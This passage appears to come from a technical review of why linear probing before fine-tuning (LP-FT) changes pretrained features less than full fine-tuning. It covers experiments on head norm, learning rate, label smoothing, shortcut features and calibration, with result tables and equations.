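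Kokate and colleagues considered whether the added input layers interfered with how the networks themselves handle electrodes. They rejected this as a full explanation because EEGPT's largest losses occurred with its own input method. Its accuracy at classifying imagined movements fell from 53.6% with the probe to 34.0% after FT. Its accuracy at classifying six types of clinical event fell from 35.2% to 19.5%, close to the chance level of 16.7%. Citing the 2022 theory, they attributed these losses to feature distortion by a randomly initialized head.

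The accuracy figures alone cannot establish this. The group used the same FT learning rate for all five networks, and it may have been too high for EEGPT. Near-chance accuracy could also mean that training failed, whereas in the distortion theory FT fits the training data well and makes its errors on other data. The paper also lists EEGPT's input method as a projection learned during the task, so the head may not have been the only untrained layer. An LP-FT run with the learning rate tuned for each network would test the explanation more directly, but the group lists LP-FT among the methods it did not evaluate.

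## Experiments that change the head before fine-tuning: probing time, norm and learning rate

LP-FT changes the features less than FT does, which could be because the probed head is accurate, its norm is large, or the learning rate is lower. All three differ between LP-FT and FT, so comparing the two methods can't separate their effects. Researchers have therefore altered the head by varying the probing time, changing the labels used to train the probe, and rescaling the trained probe.

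### Varying the length of probing

Ren and colleagues trained the head for 0 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data), roughly doubling the number from one run to the next, and then fine-tuned the whole network. Zero epochs of probing is the same as FT. For each pretrained network and task, the runs differed only in the starting head, so a lower learning rate cannot explain why their results differed.

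The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning. The image networks were pretrained on ImageNet without labels (MoCo), on ImageNet with labels, or on CIFAR-10 with labels. Tox21 is a dataset of molecules and their toxicity.

| Task | Pretraining | Probe's training accuracy | No probing | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | MoCo | 59.7% | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Flowers | ImageNet, labelled | 85.8% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
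| Flowers | CIFAR-10, labelled | 7.0% | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
| STL10 | MoCo | 91.9% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| STL10 | ImageNet, labelled | 96.3% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10, labelled | 75.2% | 86.8% | 84.8% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 56.4% | 80.4% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, labelled | 62.7% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, labelled | 11.7% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
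| Tox21 | other molecules, labelled | 79.1% | 81.3% | 79.7% | 83.3% |

The group chose the best length by validation accuracy, and it beat both extremes on test data in all ten combinations. At that length, the probe's training accuracy was usually still below its final value, so the group recommends stopping the probe before it converges. The gain over the better extreme was small, less than one point, in seven of the ten combinations. On STL10 with labelled ImageNet pretraining, it amounted to about 20 more correct classifications among the 8,000 test images.

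Probing for all 200 epochs was better than not probing in only four combinations, including all three that used MoCo. It was worse in all three that used CIFAR-10 pretraining. Ren and colleagues' explanation is that a long probe leaves little residual, so the features hardly adapt during fine-tuning, which does harm when the pretrained features don't suit the task.

But the residual does not explain the largest drop in the table. On Flowers, a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 lost 17 points when the head was probed for 200 epochs, yet the probe got only 7% of its training examples right. When all 102 classes have equal probability, the residual has a length of 0.995, and a probe this inaccurate can hardly have reduced it much. Fine-tuning therefore had about as much error left to correct as it would have had without probing. The head's norm or direction may have caused the drop, but we cannot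 determine which from the accuracy figures.

Longer probing reduced feature change, as the theory in the NTK regime predicts. Across several networks and tasks, the distance between features before and after fine-tuning fell and their cosine similarity rose. The predicted rise and fall in feature length was less reliable, and was hard to see in some runs with SimCLR and BYOL, two other methods of pretraining on unlabelled images. The group suspects that a random head has a stronger effect when pretraining did not involve classification.

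All the accuracies in the table are ID, because the test data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. The best probing length could differ on OOD data. If the distortion theory is right, the extra feature change after a short probe should do more damage there, and a longer probe might be better.

The sweep also does not show which property of the head limits feature change, because longer probing usually reduces the residual, increases the head's norm and stabilizes its direction at the same time. A fixed learning rate also affects heads differently. With stochastic gradient descent, which the group used, a larger head increases the feature extractor's gradients, so a rate that suits a random head may be too high for a probed one.

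### Exchanging heads between fine-tuned networks

Two networks can reach the same accuracy with very different features. To test whether different probing lengths produce such differences, Ren and colleagues pretrained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then probed it for seven different lengths of time before fine-tuning it on rotated and enlarged images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They combined each of the seven resulting heads with each of the seven feature extractors and tested all 49 pairs without further training.

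Accuracy was lower when the head and the feature extractor came from different runs. The drop in accuracy was large for the two feature extractors with the least probing, but among those with longer probing, the heads were almost interchangeable. Fine-tuning after little or no probing had therefore changed the features so much that heads from other runs worked badly with them.

A rotation of the features would also make the old heads useless, so this incompatibility does not show that the features had lost information. The agreement among the long-probed runs is also partly expected, since their heads all started fine-tuning close to the same converged probe. The group measured training and validation accuracy, both ID, on a three-class toy task. These measurements do not test whether a finished head fits the features of OOD examples, as the distortion theory requires.

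### Changing the residual but not the probe's accuracy

Label smoothing can vary the residual more selectively. It replaces the label (1, 0, 0, …) with a slightly less certain one. With ten classes and Ren and colleagues' setting, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. A head that fits these labels perfectly still has a residual when fine-tuning switches to ordinary labels.

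The group tried every combination of ordinary and smoothed labels in probing and fine-tuning, using STL10 and two networks pretrained on ImageNet. Smoothing the probe's labels did not change its training accuracy, which was 97% with the SimCLR network and 100% with the other.

| Labels for probing | Labels for fine-tuning | Squared feature distance, SimCLR | Accuracy, SimCLR | Squared feature distance, labelled pretraining | Accuracy, labelled pretraining |
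|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 1.79 | 93.9% | 6.72 | 97.6% |
| smoothed | smoothed | 1.73 | 94.0% | 7.39 | 97.7% |
| smoothed | ordinary | 1.84 | 94.3% | 9.28 | 97.9% |
| ordinary | smoothed | 3.04 | 93.2% | 13.88 | 97.0% |

Smoothing only the probe's labels increased feature change, though barely for the SimCLR network when measured by distance. The features also changed direction more, and 1 minus their cosine similarity more than tripled for both networks. Validation accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

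The greater feature change could be due to a smaller head norm as well as a larger residual. The smoothed probe probably had a smaller norm because, with smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 4.5, whereas with ordinary labels a larger gap always lowers the loss. The run with smoothed labels in both stages helps to separate the two explanations. Its head should be similarly small, but its residual is also small, and its features moved about as little as they did with ordinary labels in both stages. This supports the view that a larger residual itself increases feature change.

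The last row of the table shows that how far the features move is not enough to predict even ID accuracy. Feature change rose in both mismatched runs, but accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. If the probe fits its labels exactly, the residual has a length of 0.095 in both runs but points in opposite directions, so fine-tuning has to make the model more confident after smoothed probing and less confident after ordinary probing.

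### A larger head with a hidden layer

Giving the head more capacity also shrinks the residual. Ren and colleagues replaced the linear head with a two-layer one and compared the results for four pretrained networks on three styles of DomainNet image: photographs, sketches and quick line drawings. Each style was a separate task with its own validation data, so the accuracies are again ID.

The two-layer head raised the probe's training accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the features moved less in 10. But accuracy after fine-tuning rose only with the SimCLR network, on all three tasks. It fell in the other nine comparisons, including seven in which the features had moved less. On sketches, for example, the accuracy of the network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs fell from 72.5% to 69.7%.

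These results support the claim that an accurate head reduces feature change, but in most cases smaller feature change did not come with higher accuracy. The extra layer also changes what the classifier can express and how easily it overfits, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the features.

### Rescaling the head

Tomihari and Sato tested the effect of the head's norm by multiplying the head by a constant just before fine-tuning. They applied each of eight constants between 0.1 and 100 to the random head in FT and to the probed head in LP-FT. They then measured how far the features of RoBERTa-base had moved by the end of training.

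In a model trained on Amazon reviews and tested on SST-5, one of the three OOD sentiment datasets, larger head norms almost always led to smaller feature changes in both FT and LP-FT. LP-FT also changed the features less than FT did, particularly when the norms were large. The appendix covers further datasets, and the researchers describe CB as an exception to the difference between FT and LP-FT, perhaps because it has only 225 training examples.

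In FT, a smaller residual cannot explain why the features change less here, because scaling up the head makes the residual larger. With three classes, a small random head gives nearly equal probabilities and a residual of length 0.82. Multiplying the head by 100 makes it very confident but no more accurate. If it puts all its confidence in one class and is right a third of the time, the average residual length is 0.94. This is the best evidence that the head's norm has an effect of its own.

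The remaining gap between FT and LP-FT suggests that a head's direction and accuracy matter as well. A probed head with the same norm as a random head already classifies many examples correctly, so fewer features have to cross a boundary between classes. But few settings allow a comparison at equal norm. On Amazon, the random head has a norm of 0.95 and the probed head has a norm of 120. After rescaling, the norms run from about 0.1 to 95 in FT and from 12 to 12,000 in LP-FT, and only two settings of each method fall where these ranges overlap.

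A lower learning rate could also account for the gap. In their main experiments on Amazon, Tomihari and Sato gave LP-FT a tenth of FT's learning rate. They do not say whether, when they rescaled the heads, they kept these rates or adjusted them for each norm.

Their plots show feature change against norm, but not accuracy. If a network's random head is 100 times too large, its features might change little simply because the network learns badly. The researchers also selected the epoch with the best validation performance, so some models may have trained for fewer steps than others. Most importantly, the experiment supports the link from the head's norm to feature change but doesn't test whether a larger norm improves OOD accuracy.

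### Comparisons at the same learning rate

LP-FT can move the features less than FT does without using a lower learning rate. Tomihari and Sato tuned the rate for each dataset and arrived at $10^{-5}$ for both methods on RTE, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same).

| Dataset | Feature change, FT | Feature change, LP-FT | Ratio | Head norm after LP | Accuracy, LP | Accuracy, FT | Accuracy, LP-FT |
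|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 21.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 28.6 | 57.7% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| BoolQ | 22.3 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 12.7 | 64.7% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| MRPC | 21.1 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |

LP-FT reduced feature change by a factor of 6 to 11, and the learning rate did not contribute to this reduction. LP-FT also used batches of 8 examples instead of 16 or 32, so it took two to four times as many steps per epoch. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which may cancel each other more, but this seems unlikely to explain a tenfold reduction.

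The reduction is larger on datasets where the probe is more accurate, as one would expect if the residual mattered most. It doesn't increase with the head norm, since RTE has the largest norm but the smallest reduction, and the reverse is true of MRPC. Three datasets of different sizes are too few to establish the link with probe accuracy, which varies partly because the most common answer makes up a larger share of some datasets than of others.

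On one dataset, WSC, a small set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, LP did not enlarge the head, because the penalty on large weights left it with a norm of 0.0002. LP-FT then changed the features by 7.3 and FT by 9.1, a much smaller difference than on the other datasets, as the head-norm explanation predicts. But LP-FT used an unusually high learning rate of $10^{-3}$ on WSC. Every method also had the same accuracy of 63.5%, so the models probably learned little more than to give the most common answer.

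ID accuracy differed by at most about two points on the three datasets with equal learning rates, and FT was slightly better on MRPC. The large reduction in feature change again had little effect on ID performance. These datasets have no OOD test.

### When LP-FT depends on a tiny learning rate

For image networks, the learning rate seems to matter more. Trivedi and colleagues needed very small rates, $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, to get acceptable LP-FT results. On DomainNet, they trained both methods for 20 epochs but used a rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ for LP-FT and $3\times10^{-4}$ for FT, 1,000 times higher. The features' CKA scores, 0.92 for LP-FT and 0.61 for FT, therefore reflect different learning rates as well as different starting heads.

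This finding counts against the idea that an accurate head is enough to protect the features, because the same probed head led to poor results when fine-tuning took larger steps. But the low learning rate may itself be a consequence of the probe. In the NTK analysis, the logit change that comes through the features grows with the square of the head's norm, so a practitioner who starts from a head with 26 times the norm has to lower the learning rate by a factor of about 680 to keep the logits from changing too fast. The features then move 1/26 as far per step for the same residual.

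By this reasoning, the norm and the learning rate are partly the same explanation. The thousandfold difference on DomainNet is about what a 30-fold larger head would require. Trivedi and colleagues trained their probes for 200 epochs at a learning rate of 30, which may well have produced large heads. This is an inference, because their comparison does not include the head norm.

Running both methods at the same learning rate would not be enough to separate the head's effect from the rate's. At $3\times10^{-7}$, FT might barely train its random head in 20 epochs, so its features would change little because the model had learned little. At $3\times10^{-4}$, LP-FT might destroy a good starting point within a few steps. A better test would try a range of rates for each head and compare models that fit the training data equally well. Kumar and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method,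 so their accuracy comparison is fair but doesn't separate the two effects.

Batch normalization can also change the features, even when the weights hardly change. During training, these layers use the mean and spread of the current batch, and they keep running averages for use on test data. The averages update whenever training data pass through the network, whatever the learning rate. Unless frozen, they drift towards the statistics of the fine-tuning data.

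For DomainNet, Trivedi and colleagues describe freezing the batch normalization layers during LP-FT but not during FT. Some of LP-FT's advantage in OOD accuracy there (79.9% against 45.2%) could come from the frozen layers. RoBERTa's large reductions in feature change on RTE, BoolQ and MRPC cannot come from frozen batch statistics, because the network uses layer normalization, which treats each example separately and stores no averages.

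It is also common to train the head at a high learning rate and the feature extractor at a low one. Ren and colleagues expect this to work much like probing first, because the head settles and the residual becomes small before the features have moved far. The two-timescale fine-tuning that Boursier and Flammarion analyse is the limiting case of this approach, but there the head keeps adjusting as the features change. In LP-FT, a single learning rate has to suit both a large head that is nearly trained and features that may still need to adapt.

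## Tests with shortcut features: the simplicity-bias explanation

The simplicity-bias explanation is about which features a classifier uses, and measuring how much the features change cannot show this. An experimenter can test the explanation by adding a shortcut feature that predicts the label in the training data but not at test time. Trivedi and colleagues did this by attaching handwritten digits to photographs.

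### Why a probe might avoid a shortcut

Trivedi and colleagues build on a definition by Shah and colleagues, who call a feature simple if a model can use it with a decision boundary made of few straight pieces. They argue that FT is prone to simplicity bias because it can change the whole network to suit the easiest feature. LP has to use the frozen features. If pretraining has made these rich, the probe can use complex properties such as an animal's shape and relies less on the shortcut. The FT stage of LP-FT then stays near the probe's solution and keeps most of this advantage.

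They offer this account as a complement to feature distortion because LP-FT did not beat FT on every kind of robustness. When they added noise, blur and similar corruptions to CIFAR-10 test images, FT reached 74.3% and LP-FT 69.2%. On DomainNet images altered to fool the network, FT reached 41.6% and LP-FT 19.3%. They conclude that limiting distortion is not enough, and suspect that staying close to the probe can keep a network from learning complex features the task requires.

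These results are a reason to look for a second explanation, but they don't show that FT relies on shortcuts, since FT was the more robust method in both tests. The group's other hint is that FT on DomainNet had high training accuracy but only 76.1% on ID test data. Ordinary overfitting could also explain that gap, and a shortcut that holds throughout the training source would still work on ID test data.

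### The dominoes experiment

For the controlled test, the group assigned one MNIST digit to each CIFAR-10 class (2 for birds, for example) and joined a photograph and a digit into a single image, called a domino. The photograph always determines the label. In the three training sets, the digit matches the photograph's class in 95%, 99% and 100% of the images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if the group used all of them, about 2,500, 500 and 0 images have a mismatched digit.

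They started from a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained the probe for 100 epochs and fine-tuned for 20. For the OOD tests, they took the photographs from STL10 instead of CIFAR-10. One test set keeps the matching digits. The other pairs photographs and digits at random, so they match only 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on both, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 95%, matching | 95%, random | 99%, matching | 99%, random | 100%, matching | 100%, random |
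|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 91.6% | 79.1% | 93.9% | 78.6% | 95.1% | 77.0% |
| FT | 98.1% | 60.2% | 99.3% | 36.3% | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 97.9% | 84.2% | 94.8% | 78.1% | 95.9% | 75.5% |
| Training from random weights | 91.2% | 18.2% | 96.0% | 12.0% | 94.4% | 10.6% |

Both test sets use STL10 photographs, so the drop in accuracy from matching to random digits isolates the effect of the digit. At 100% correlation, this drop is 18 points for LP, 20 for LP-FT and 71 for FT. The network trained from random weights scores about 10% with random digits, the same as a model that uses only the digit would.

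When the same pretrained network was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, without digits, FT beat LP by more than five points on OOD data. With added digits that matched 95% of the time, FT was 19 points behind LP on random pairs. The photographs and the type of starting head were the same, so the easy feature is the most likely cause of the reversal.

### Why LP-FT beats LP only at 95% correlation

LP-FT beats LP by 5.1 points on random pairs at 95% correlation, but loses to it by 0.5 points at 99% and 1.5 points at 100%. Trivedi and colleagues attribute this to moderate feature change, which they say helps when the correlation is not too extreme and otherwise increases reliance on the digit.

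The counterexamples suggest that this happens because fine-tuning reduces the probe's remaining training error in whatever way the data allow. With 2,500 contradictory dominoes, a network that relies on the digit keeps making training errors, so it has to get better at recognizing the photographs. If there are no contradictory dominoes, relying more on the digit reduces the loss just as well and isn't penalized during training.

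Even at 95%, LP-FT does not seem to rely less on the digit than LP does. LP-FT drops 13.7 points from matching to random digits, and LP drops 12.5. LP-FT does better on random pairs because it recognises the photographs better.

The reversal at 99% is too small to be strong evidence with three runs. Fine-tuning also changed the probe much less at the two higher correlations. It raised accuracy with matching digits by 6.4 points at 95% but by about one point at 99% and 100%. The group chose its training settings by grid search, so a lower learning rate could be part of the reason.

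### The same failure as feature distortion

Feature distortion can also produce this pattern, for example in a small linear model. Suppose each input contains two numbers, a photograph signal and a digit signal. The training inputs are (1, 4) with label 1 and (−1, −4) with label −1, so the digit signal is stronger in the raw input. The pretrained features are the photograph signal at full strength and the digit signal at one tenth of its raw strength. The test input is (1, −4), whose photograph matches label 1 and whose digit matches label −1, and the correct output is 1.

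| Method | Output from photograph, training input | Output from digit, training input | Output for (1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP from a head of 0 | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.724 |
| FT from a head of 0 | 0.456 | 0.544 | −0.088 |
| LP-FT | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.724 |

All three methods fit the training data exactly, but FT puts the test input in the wrong class. In the notation of the two-layer linear model, gradient flow on one training example gives

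$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2r\left(B^\top Bx + \lVert v\rVert^2 x\right)$$

The first term, learning through the head, adds only 0.16 times as much output from the digit as from the photograph, because pretraining has made the digit feature small. The second term, learning through the features, adds 16 times as much output from the digit, because it depends on the raw input. LP has only the first term. In LP-FT, the second term contributes nothing because the probe leaves no residual.

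The distortion account describes the same failure differently. The training data cover the direction (1, 4) but not (4, −1). FT strengthens the features in the covered direction and ends with a head about half the size of the probe's. The features of (4, −1) have not changed, so the smaller head cuts the prediction there from 3.41 to 1.69. This loss puts (1, −4) in the wrong class. In this model, the shortcut determines which signal FT strengthens, and distortion describes the resulting mismatch, so FT's failure on dominoes cannot be evidence against distortion.

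Another result links smaller feature changes to less use of shortcuts. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compares nearly linear training with ordinary training on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Early in training, the nearly linear run learned the background shortcut less and had higher test accuracy. This advantage later disappeared, and the ordinary runs finished slightly ahead. If LP-FT keeps fine-tuning close to linear, it might give similar protection, but perhaps only temporarily.

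The two explanations can be told apart if the pretrained features carry the digit at full strength. The digit then contributes 94% of the probe's output, and the probe predicts −0.882 for the test input. Because the probe has no residual, LP-FT doesn't change the features and keeps the wrong answer. Avoiding distortion therefore doesn't ensure robustness when the probe has already learned the shortcut.

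### Training the head and the features on different data

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of a shortcut's damage comes from the head and how much from the features. They blended a digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. In the clean training set the digits were random, and in the skewed set nearly all matched the class. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error rate of 4.3% on clean test images after fine-tuning on the clean set and 25.3% after fine-tuning on the skewed set.

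They then trained the two parts of the network side by side on different versions of the data. When the feature extractor was trained on clean images and only the head was trained on skewed images containing the shortcut, the error rate rose by just 0.1% of the 21-point difference. This supports the claim that a probe can avoid a shortcut, but the feature extractor had been trained to classify the same images with uninformative digits, which is not true of one pretrained on ImageNet.

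When the feature extractor instead learned from skewed images and the head from clean ones, about 76% of the extra error disappeared, leaving an error rate of roughly 9%. The features still held much of the information about the photographs, but the head trained on skewed data had not used it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson report the related finding that retraining the head on reweighted data recovers features that the original head made little use of.

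The protection is weaker for some shortcuts. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for recognising blond hair, a head trained on skewed data accounted for 6% of the extra error with a ResNet-18 and about 18% with a ConvNeXt, a newer image network.

### Three ways to modify the probe

If the probe determines how much LP-FT relies on a shortcut, a better probe should improve the final model. Trivedi and colleagues tested three changes to the LP step, all of which work on the frozen feature vectors and therefore need little computation:

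- Virtual adversarial training (VAT) finds the small change to a feature vector that alters the head's predicted probabilities the most, and penalises the head for that alteration.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbations (UDP) move the feature vector in the direction that makes the prediction most uncertain. The head then learns from these harder examples, which should give it a wider margin between classes.
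- The third method, which the group calls a soup, trains 5, 10 or 20 sparse heads together and averages their weights. Each head uses only some of the features, so the average should depend less on any single one.

On dominoes with random digits, LP-FT with a modified probe was at least 2 points more accurate than ordinary LP-FT and at least 20 points more accurate than FT at all three correlations. On STL10 photographs, VAT and UDP also improved accuracy with matching digits, so they did not improve one test result by worsening the other.

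The group also applied VAT and UDP only during fine-tuning, after ordinary linear probing. Accuracy on random pairs was then lower than when they were applied during probing, by up to 4 points for UDP and by less for VAT. This fits the claim that the starting head matters, although the two stages also differ in length and in which weights can change.

The gains were much smaller on real datasets. The table gives OOD accuracy after fine-tuning and the CKA similarity between the final and pretrained features on ID data.

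| Probe before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, OOD | CIFAR-10, CKA | DomainNet, OOD | DomainNet, CKA | Living-17, OOD | Living-17, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.785 | 79.9% | 0.922 | 82.6% | 0.989 |
| VAT | 89.0% | 0.784 | 80.1% | 0.937 | 82.5% | 0.989 |
| UDP | 88.5% | 0.776 | 79.7% | 0.966 | 82.7% | 0.989 |
| Soup | 88.9% | 0.781 | 80.1% | 0.928 | 81.6% | 0.985 |

Only CIFAR-10 shows a clear improvement, of about two points. On DomainNet and Living-17, the changes range from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of one point. All eight variants in the group's appendix reached between 88.3% and 89.0% on CIFAR-10, so the gain does not depend on one lucky setting. But when the group repeated the test with a larger network, a ResNet-101 pretrained with SimCLR, the best variant gained only about 0.4 points, and several did worse than ordinary LP-FT.

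### Higher accuracy without less feature change

The CIFAR-10 scores are the best evidence that something besides the amount of feature change affects robustness. All the modified probes raised OOD accuracy, but none brought the final features closer to the pretrained ones. In the appendix, CKA ranges from 0.74 to 0.78 across the eight variants, slightly below the 0.785 of ordinary LP-FT. On DomainNet, UDP kept the features closer to the pretrained ones, but OOD accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

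Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the extra benefit of the modified probes should not be attributed only to less distortion. Their conclusion holds for the average amount of feature change, but CKA on ID data cannot rule out a difference in how unevenly the features moved.

The scores also don't show that the networks rely less on simple features, because the real datasets had no planted shortcut and the group could measure only accuracy. VAT raised ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 96.1%, so most of its 2.2-point OOD gain may come from VAT producing a better classifier overall. The results for the other two methods are more informative because their ID accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary LP-FT.

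The heads account for part of the improvement. Before fine-tuning, the UDP and soup probes were about 1.7 points better than the ordinary probe on OOD data, although they were about one point worse on ID data. Fine-tuning seems to have preserved this advantage. The modified probes probably also differed from the ordinary one in norm and residual, which the group did not hold fixed. The experiment shows that the choice of head matters beyond its effect on CKA, but it does not identify which property of the head is responsible.

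### When the probe itself learns the shortcut

The account depends on a probe that mostly ignores the shortcut, but linear probes have a simplicity bias of their own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace it to the way a logistic regression chooses among heads that all fit the data. Gradient descent, or a very weak penalty on large weights, leads to the head with the smallest norm. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$ and $u_k$ is the head's weight after rescaling that direction to variance 1, the squared norm is

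$$\lVert v\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{u_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A direction with 100 times the variance therefore needs a squared weight 100 times smaller to have the same effect on the probe's output. The easiest features for a probe to use are those that vary most in the pretrained feature vectors, whether or not they look simple in the image. The digits in the dominoes experiment may do little harm to LP because ImageNet pretraining gives them little variance.

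Whitening removes this preference by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. On Waterbirds, it raised a probe's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 points. It also helped on CelebA, but did not help significantly on MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these words may not be simple features and may be partly necessary for the task. They fitted their probes after fine-tuning the networks, so their results are evidence about what linear heads learn but do not test LP-FT.

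If the probe gives almost all its weight to the shortcut, fine-tuning is unlikely to correct it. The gradient reaches the feature extractor through the head, so features with no weight in the head receive no direct gradient at first. If the shortcut also fits nearly all the training labels, the remaining error is too small to change the head much. Trivedi and colleagues make a similar argument for improving the probe before fine-tuning.

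In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) directly tested LP-FT on features that already depended on a shortcut. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on images with an artificial cue, such as a Fashion-MNIST picture of clothing attached to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Between 60% and 90% of the training images contained the cue. They then adapted each network with 2,500 images without the cue, either by fine-tuning the whole network or by LP-FT with a new head.

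With the clothing cue in 60% of the original images, LP-FT reached 73.2% accuracy on test images without a cue and 38.0% on those with a random cue. Ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate reached 77.4% and 43.8% on the same two tests. LP-FT was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on random cues in all 12 combinations of dataset and cue frequency. When the group kept the cue and replaced the photograph, LP-FT followed the cue less often, but it was also less accurate on images without any cue, so part of this difference may come from a weaker classifier.

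The linear theory of distortion may explain why neither method removed the shortcut. Images without the cue do not cover the direction in which the cue varies, so fine-tuning on them barely changes how the features respond to it. Lubana and colleagues had more success with their own method, which also trains on images with the cue and penalises differences between each class's average features with and without it. This method reached 67.5% with random cues, but scored about one point lower than LP-FT on images without a cue.

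## Calibration: a cause of the robustness gain or a side effect of the head

LP-FT can change a model's confidence as well as its features. Better calibration might contribute to the gain in OOD accuracy, or the change in confidence might only be a by-product of starting fine-tuning with a large-norm head.

### Measuring and correcting overconfidence

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

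$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin.

Suppose a two-class model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them, the winning logit is 4 higher than the other, and in the remaining 40 it is 1 higher. The last column shows the confidence after temperature scaling, with all logits divided by 3.

| Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence after scaling |
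|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with a logit gap of 4 | 48 | 80% | 98.2% | 79.1% |
| 40 with a logit gap of 1 | 24 | 60% | 73.1% | 58.3% |

Temperature scaling reduces expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.2% to 1.2% and maximum calibration error (MCE) from 18.2% to 1.7%. The model gets the same 72 examples right before and after scaling. The temperature is usually the value that minimizes cross-entropy loss on validation data.

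Accuracy stays the same because $f_j > f_k$ implies $f_j/T > f_k/T$ for any positive temperature $T$. Tomihari and Sato point out that temperature scaling is the same as shrinking the head:

$$\frac{f(x)}{T}=\frac{V}{T}\phi(x)+\frac{b}{T}$$

The size of a finished head therefore affects confidence but not accuracy, so rescaling the finished models could not change LP-FT's 9.6-point lead over FT in the 2022 OOD accuracy averages.

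### How confidence could act during fine-tuning

Rescaling the head before fine-tuning is different because it changes the residuals that drive the feature updates. Label smoothing and shorter probing also change these residuals.

However, a well-calibrated model can have larger residuals than a poorly calibrated one. A two-class model that always gives each class a probability of 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but each of its residuals has a length of 0.71. A two-class model that is always right with 80% confidence has an ECE of 20%, but each of its residuals has a length of 0.28.

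Calibration determines the average residual at each predicted probability. Among all examples to which a model assigns probability $p_k$ for class $k$, the average residual for that class is the share that belong to it minus $p_k$, which is the calibration gap. If a model is 90% confident and right 70% of the time, the average residual for the predicted class is −0.2, so fine-tuning tends to lower its confidence.

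Correcting this overconfidence before fine-tuning would make the residuals longer. Dividing the logits by 2.6 lowers the confidence to 70% but raises the average residual length from 0.48 to 0.59, because the model assigns lower probability to its correct answers. It also reduces the head norm by the same factor. A calibrated starting head could therefore increase or reduce feature change, depending on which effect is stronger.

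Test-set ECE is also a poor measure of this mechanism, because the residuals that drive fine-tuning come from the training data. When a logistic regression with an unpenalised bias has converged, its residuals on the training set sum to zero for each class. Such a probe can therefore have the right average confidence on the training data when fine-tuning starts and still be overconfident on new examples.

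Update size can also affect calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes FINCH, which adjusts the learning rate to the loss. The researchers had language models state their confidence on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. In one setting, standard fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points and FINCH by 9.1. Better calibration can thus result from gentler fine-tuning without causing any gain in accuracy.

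### Does a large head cause overconfidence?

Tomihari and Sato tested their view that the large head makes LP-FT overconfident by measuring calibration before and after temperature scaling. On RTE, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error from 21.16% to 5.13% for FT and from 21.72% to 5.48% for LP-FT. It reduced maximum calibration error from 53.11% to 25.87% for FT and from 63.95% to 13.94% for LP-FT.

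The nearly equal ECEs are surprising if head norm is the main cause, because the LP-FT head was about 40 times as large. But FT spreads the features apart, so it can produce large logit gaps and become overconfident even with a small head.

The tie on RTE is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its ECE cannot exceed its error rate. The error rates on RTE were about 25% for FT and 23% for LP-FT. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was about 96% and 98%, so neither ECE could have been much higher.

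The other datasets allow a broader test. The table lists them by the norm of the LP-FT head; under FT, the head's norm stays below 1. The new datasets are CoLA, for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, for judging whether a film review is positive.

| Dataset | Head norm, LP-FT | ECE, FT | ECE, LP-FT | MCE, FT | MCE, LP-FT | ECE, LoRA | ECE, LP then LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
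| WSC | 0.1 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| MRPC | 11.2 | 10.7% | 10.4% | 61.8% | 74.4% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| BoolQ | 12.7 | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.3% | 40.8% | 8.9% | 14.1% |
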